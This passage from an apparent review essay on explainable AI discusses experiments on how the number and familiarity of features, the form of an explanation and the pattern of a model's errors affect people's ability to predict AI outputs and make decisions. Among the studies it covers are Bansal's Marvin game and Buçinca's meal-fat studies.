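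The familiar features are more useful for almost every other purpose. An applicant who has never missed a payment can see that the bank's record is wrong and that the correct score is 63. With the obscure features, the applicant can't tell whether a delinquency index of 1.5 is a mistake. The familiar features also let the applicant see that asking for $7,000 instead of $10,000 would gain the three missing points. Reducing the delinquency index to 1.2 would have the same effect, but the applicant can't learn from the explanation how to do that.

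An experiment that compared only these two models could not separate the effect of familiarity from that of length. Researchers would need all four combinations:

| | Three features | Six features |
|---|---|---|
| **Obscure** | Short and obscure | Long and obscure |
| **Familiar** | Short and familiar | Long and familiar |

A study could separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of familiarity by comparing three features with six when the names are equally familiar, and obscure names with familiar ones when the number of features is the same. Relabelling the features, as Celar and Byrne did, would keep the arithmetic constant. One group could see two "missed payments" and another a "delinquency index" of 2, with the same eight points deducted for each. The short and long models would also need to be equally accurate and give the same decisions in the test cases, as in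 the flat-price experiments.

Comparing the four groups would also show whether length matters more when the features are obscure. An extra familiar feature might add only a few seconds of reading, while an extra obscure one would also require people to look up a definition. The experiments with imaginary aliens make this plausible, because a new term slowed people down more than an extra line did. If so, limiting the number of features would help most with models whose features people don't recognise.

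The experimenters would have to control more than the features' names. Rossberg and colleagues illustrate their questionnaire with a credit score that ranges from 18.4 to 118.65. Most applicants would recognise the term, but few could say whether 56.95 is a good score. The experimenters could separate comprehension from approval by choosing obscure and familiar features that people consider equally relevant and fair.

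They would also have to decide what counts as one feature. In *Improving Explanations*, some models treated each type of contract as a separate yes-or-no feature. One explanation therefore used two features to convey one familiar fact, that a customer had a two-year contract. It listed the contract as not month-to-month and not one-year, and the reader had to work out the rest.

Real explanations also often mix familiar and obscure features. Rossberg and colleagues leave open whether confusion grows with the number of obscure features or whether a single one is enough to cause it. An experiment could test this by keeping the total at five features and varying how many are obscure, from none to five. If the first obscure feature caused most of the confusion, replacing two out of three obscure features with familiar ones would help little.

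## Whether easier prediction leads to better decisions

People usually consult a model to help them make a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, so being able to predict its output helps only if it leads them to decide better. In the flat-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the people who predicted the model best priced flats no more accurately than others and were among the worst at correcting its largest errors. Other experiments suggest that people use a model better when its mistakes follow a simple pattern and they have fewer features to search for that pattern. But prediction tests and decision tests can favour different explanations, and people can wrongly believe they can predict a model.

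### A game about an unreliable adviser

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn which cases a model gets wrong. A model's error boundary, as the paper uses the term, separates these cases from the ones the model gets right. It is different from the rule the model uses to decide. A doctor might be unable to follow a model's calculation but still learn that the model fails for older patients with high blood pressure, and overrule it only for them.

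In the experiment, Mechanical Turk workers played a game in which objects came along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Players could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. The researchers decided at random which objects counted as defective, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could only earn money by working out which ones Marvin got wrong.

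If *p* is the chance that Marvin is wrong about an object, accepting earns on average

4(1 − *p*) − 16*p* = 4 − 20*p* cents

Accepting therefore earns money on average only when the chance of an error is below 20%. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) describes a companion experiment with the same payments, in which Marvin was right about 80% of 100 objects. A player who always accepted would have earned nothing on average, while one who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would have earned about $3.20.

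In one game, Marvin was wrong about small circles. One player learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on several small blue ones and learned to overrule Marvin on those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, the player apparently realised that colour didn't matter and made no further errors. Most of the player's wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

### Which errors people learned

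Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game and varied the number of features that players could see, such as colour, shape and size, from two to seven. Players generally earned less when they could see more features, probably because they had more possible patterns to rule out. If each feature has two values and Marvin's errors depend on two features, then *n* visible features allow 2*n*(*n* − 1) patterns, which is four for two features, 12 for three and 84 for seven.

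The visible features described the object and were distinct from the features Marvin used, which could include some that players never saw. In the flat-price experiments, everyone saw the same eight facts and only the model's formula changed. The two results are therefore compatible, but they support different design choices. Removing a feature from a medical model doesn't remove it from the patient's notes, so a doctor looking for a pattern in the model's errors may have just as many facts to search.

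The researchers also varied how complicated the pattern of Marvin's errors was. Players earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than on two, such as red squares and small circles. But when he failed on only one kind, players earned more if that kind was defined by more properties, with the number of visible features held constant. The researchers attribute this to the errors being more specific. The number of conditions is therefore an unreliable guide to how hard a model's errors are to learn, just as it was to how hard a rule is to follow.

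Randomness had the clearest effect. The table shows four versions of the game, in which a formula such as "small circle" described where Marvin tended to fail.

| Chance of error if the object fits the formula | Chance of error if it doesn't | Players who chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 0% | Rose to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed close to 50% |

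Players could cope when Marvin was sometimes right where they expected it to be wrong, although they were slower to trust it. They hardly improved when Marvin also made occasional mistakes where they expected it to be right. In that version, accepting a recommendation about an object Marvin was expected to get right earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, and each unexpected mistake cancelled the earnings from four good decisions. Players therefore had less to gain from learning the pattern. But in the companion experiment, Bansal compared players' scores with the best possible score for each version, and by that measure players still did worst when Marvin could make mistakes on both kinds of object.

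This matters for image classifiers that use few features. Norrenbrock and colleagues' bird classifier confuses two cowbird species when the red eye is hidden, which is the kind of simple pattern that players learned. If the classifier also makes scattered mistakes on other birds, knowing about the eye will be less useful. Limiting each class to five features doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors can be described simply.

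The evidence has some weaknesses. Bansal and colleagues present the scores as charts, without significance tests. They also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as probable spam. This left about 19 workers per version and may have excluded people who tried but couldn't find the pattern. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little research since their study has compared different patterns of AI errors.

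The benefit did seem to come from knowing the pattern of Marvin's errors. In Bansal's companion experiment, players described in their own words when Marvin was wrong. Those who described the pattern correctly scored highest, followed by those who were partly right. In another version of the experiment, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. When the improved Marvin made mistakes on objects it had previously got right, players earned less than the researchers estimated they would have with the original Marvin.

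A slightly less accurate model can therefore lead to better decisions if people know which mistakes it makes. Bansal and colleagues recommend weighing the accuracy each extra feature adds against how much harder it makes the model's errors to learn. This trade-off would be a better reason to limit features than the size of human memory, but designers would have to measure both effects for their own model. Players in the game saw no explanations and learned only from immediate feedback on every decision. A bank clerk might wait years to find out that a loan recommendation was wrong, and may never find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

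### Predicting the AI and judging the food

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared prediction and decision-making directly. In both of its online experiments, people saw 24 photographs of meals, along with explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time.

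The prediction experiment had 183 participants after exclusions. They knew the meal's actual fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 participants judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw its recommendation with an explanation.

Everyone who saw explanations saw two kinds, each with 12 photographs. One kind showed four photographs of meals that the AI identified as similar. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Both could reveal a mistake. For a plate of churros with chocolate, the similar meals were sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. For a plate of apples and beets, the list included avocados and bacon.

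| Result | Predicting, similar meals | Predicting, ingredients | Deciding, similar meals | Deciding, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this form | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI went wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, while people who made decisions trusted and preferred those that listed ingredients. All these differences were statistically significant, although the difference in decision-makers' preferences was only just significant (p = 0.05). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

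Only the decision experiment showed that the forms also differed in how well they helped people catch the AI's mistakes. People predicted the AI equally well with either form, with 64% correct overall. When they made their own decisions and the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 15 percentage points more often with similar meals than with ingredients (p = 0.01). When the AI was right, there was no significant difference. The decision-makers nevertheless preferred ingredients, which left them more exposed to the AI's mistakes. People in the prediction experiment preferred similar meals, but their accuracy gave designers no reason to choose that form.

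Explanations improved decisions a little. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone, and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation (p = 0.02 for the difference between the last two). But someone who always followed the AI would have been right 75% of the time. The main benefit came from having the model's recommendation, as it did with apartment prices.

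Buçinca and colleagues think the two experiments gave different results because people have to study an AI's explanation to predict what the AI will do, but can make a decision after only glancing at it. An in-person version gives this idea some support. Its 11 participants made decisions while thinking aloud, which presumably made them study the explanations more closely, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction experiment had. The group was very small and mostly graduate students, so the difference could have other causes.

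The researchers compared two forms of explanation, not two lengths, but their account suggests a problem for tests of length. A long explanation may do well in a study where participants have to read all of it, then go unread at work. A short one is more likely to be read but may leave out evidence that a person needs to overrule the model. A prediction test can't show whether the benefit of being read outweighs the loss of that evidence.

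Bansal's thesis comes closer to testing the effect of explanation length. About 100 people per condition judged beer or book reviews, or answered questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw the evidence for the AI's first choice, and others also saw the evidence for its second choice. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but none of the explanations helped more than showing the AI's confidence alone. For the beer reviews and law questions, seeing evidence for only the first choice made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

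A third version showed the second argument only when the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less often in those cases, where it was more likely to be wrong. This suggests that the best length may depend on the AI's confidence, with a short explanation when it is confident and a counter-argument when it isn't.

### Teachers and property workers

Prediction tests, even if imperfect, might give different results for people who know the field. For *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. The education workers used models that predicted whether a Portuguese secondary school student would fail, and the real estate workers used models that predicted whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000.

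The researchers compared four kinds of display:

- a decision tree, with its diagram
- a linear regression, with its formula
- a random forest, which served as the black box
- the same kind of black box with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction

Each person used one of the first two models and one of the last two. For each model, they predicted its output for one student or house. For another student or house, they named the feature that mattered most to the model overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

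Neither task showed a significant difference between the simple models and the black boxes. People predicted best with the plain black box in the education study and with the black box plus SHAP in the housing study. In both studies, people found the simple models more confusing. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works.

This is weaker evidence against simple models than it may seem. All participants, including those with the plain black box, saw an overview that ranked the features by their importance to the model, so the black-box group had something closer to a short summary than to no explanation. The result may mean that a ranked list of features works as well as a full formula or tree diagram, which would support short explanations but not simple models.

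The study compared different kinds of model, not short and long versions of the same tree or formula, so it didn't isolate the effect of the number of features. The original student dataset had 33 features and the housing dataset had 20. Each person made only one prediction per model, so the results for each group are imprecise, and the study could have missed a real difference.

Many people with a simple decision tree named the feature in its first or last question as the most important, even when the overview ranked another feature higher. The simple formula suited the question about overall importance, but people did relatively badly when applying it to a particular student or house. Similarly, a person with a five-feature formula could know which feature has the largest weight and still get a particular prediction wrong.

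Bell and colleagues attribute much of this to information overload. Participants reported being confused in a third of cases. In the education study, confused participants predicted the output less accurately than the others with every display except the plain black box, which had the least to read. But the researchers didn't cause the confusion by adding information, so participants may have reported it because they were struggling for some other reason. Some of the groups were also as small as 14.

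The teachers in this study were closer to real users than the participants in most experiments, but their task was still artificial. The researchers acknowledge that the teachers had no connection with any real student and that predicting a model's output may be a poor measure of how people use the model. The study therefore shows how prediction results extend to people who work in the field, but not how they extend to those people's decisions.

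### Feeling able to predict a system

In many studies, participants only rate whether they understand an explanation. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire that measures this feeling more carefully. People rate six statements from 1 to 7, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and the average is their perceived predictability. Researchers can then compare it with people's actual ability, measured as the share of the system's outputs that they predict correctly.

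Two of the statements are about whether people have seen enough of the system, and two others are about whether it follows a consistent pattern with reasons they can identify. These pairs cover different causes of uncertainty. Watching more outputs helps someone who has seen only three, but it doesn't help anyone predict a coin toss. The last two statements are about predictability in general.

In the first test of the final questionnaire, 200 people rated invented systems that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Their ratings differed clearly between the systems designed to be more predictable and those designed to be less predictable. The second experiment used a real program that labelled restaurant reviews positive or negative by adding up scores for their words. The program made systematic mistakes with negation, such as labelling "Wasn't good..." as positive. Another 200 people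 studied 20 of its decisions and then predicted how it would label new sentences.

Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw how much each word mattered, either as coloured highlighting or as a bar chart with the same numbers. Some could also type in their own sentences. Two other groups saw no explanations and used versions of the program with random changes to the word scores.

| What changed | Perceived predictability | Correct predictions |
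|---|---|---|
| Highlighting instead of a bar chart | Higher (p = 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Random changes to the word scores | No significant difference | Lower (p < 0.001) |

Changing the format affected how well people felt they could predict the program but not how well they actually could, while randomness affected their actual ability but not the feeling. Across all participants, the correlation between the two was only 0.05 (p = 0.48), so asking users whether a program was predictable would have told a designer almost nothing about how well they could predict it.

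In a statistical model that accounted for other ratings, Schuff and colleagues found that people who felt more able to predict the program were somewhat more accurate than others with similar levels of trust. The same model linked higher trust to lower accuracy among people who felt equally able to predict the program. Trust and perceived predictability tend to rise together, so these two tendencies may partly cancel out, which would help explain the very low overall correlation.

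The researchers suspect that people didn't notice the randomness because they relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive. People couldn't do this with the coloured shapes, so they had to consider what they knew about the system. A short list of familiar features, like the reviews, may remind people of what they already believe, and they may mistake that for knowledge of the model.

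The highlighting and the bar chart contained the same number of words and the same scores, so the experiment didn't test how length affects either measure. It does show that ratings of predictability, like ratings of how plausible a rule sounds, can't replace a test of what people can do. Perceived predictability and trust aren't interchangeable either, since the highlighting made the program feel more predictable than the bar chart did but lowered people's trust in it.

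### Doctors, tutors and language models

Experts might need shorter explanations because they already know what most features mean, or they might prefer longer ones because they can use the detail. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that the amount of detail should match the user's expertise. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't specify how many features an explanation should include, and some recent studies with experts don't test this.

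Furby and colleagues tested a skin-diagnosis model that used 22 concepts. Twelve dermatology consultants and trainees diagnosed ten images each, and they could change the concepts to see how the model's diagnosis responded. The model diagnosed about 70% of these images correctly, and the doctors about 78%. Doctors who changed concepts were about as accurate as those who didn't (79% and 78%).

The doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 82% of the images where they left the concepts unchanged and 66% of those where they changed some (p = 0.03). Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helped the doctors avoid trusting the model too much. But the doctors may have changed the concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis, in which case the changes did not affect their trust.

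In the same project, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The concepts were facts such as the total value of the player's cards. With an accurate model, people chose the recommended strategy's best move 91% of the time if they saw the concepts and 85% if they saw only the advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81% and 78%. The overall benefit of seeing the concepts was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but letting people change them brought no significant further improvement. Explanations can therefore improve decisions as well as predictions. Neither study varied the number of concepts, so they don't show whether the doctors would have done better with five than with 22.

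Experts' ratings are no easier to interpret than other people's. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts often explained a diagnosis by ruling out the alternatives, but gave low scores to computer-generated explanations that did the same. They also often combined several kinds of argument in one explanation, which may be a reason to offer experts more than a short list of symptoms. However, the researchers acknowledge that their design doesn't match a realistic clinical setting.

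Studies of high-stakes decisions can also measure participants' impressions of the AI. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), visual explanations made an AI seem more reliable to participants (p = 0.005) but didn't significantly change how accurate they thought it was. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used more informative measures for loan applications, recording separately whether people made the right decision and whether they agreed with the AI. A test of explanation size would need both measures, since agreeing with the AI helps only when it is right.

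Language models raise a further difficulty because their explanations are often sentences instead of lists of features. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other participants did a tutoring task without AI or with help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Those with help saw GPT-4's answer alone, with written reasons, with highlighted text, or with both. These conditions differ in both the amount of reading and the kind of explanation, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The study also didn't test whether two written reasons would work better than six.

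Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes prompting a model to act as a person in a user study. One of the studies it adapts was about drinking and driving, and the researchers replaced that subject with five unnamed features because a model might already have learned the formula for blood alcohol. Such simulations cost little and could help researchers choose which explanations to test on people. But they are a doubtful way to find out how many features a person can follow, since a language model doesn't get bored by a long formula or skip the explanation to finish sooner. Researchers would first have to show that simulated participants slow down and make mistakes at the same formula lengths as real ones.
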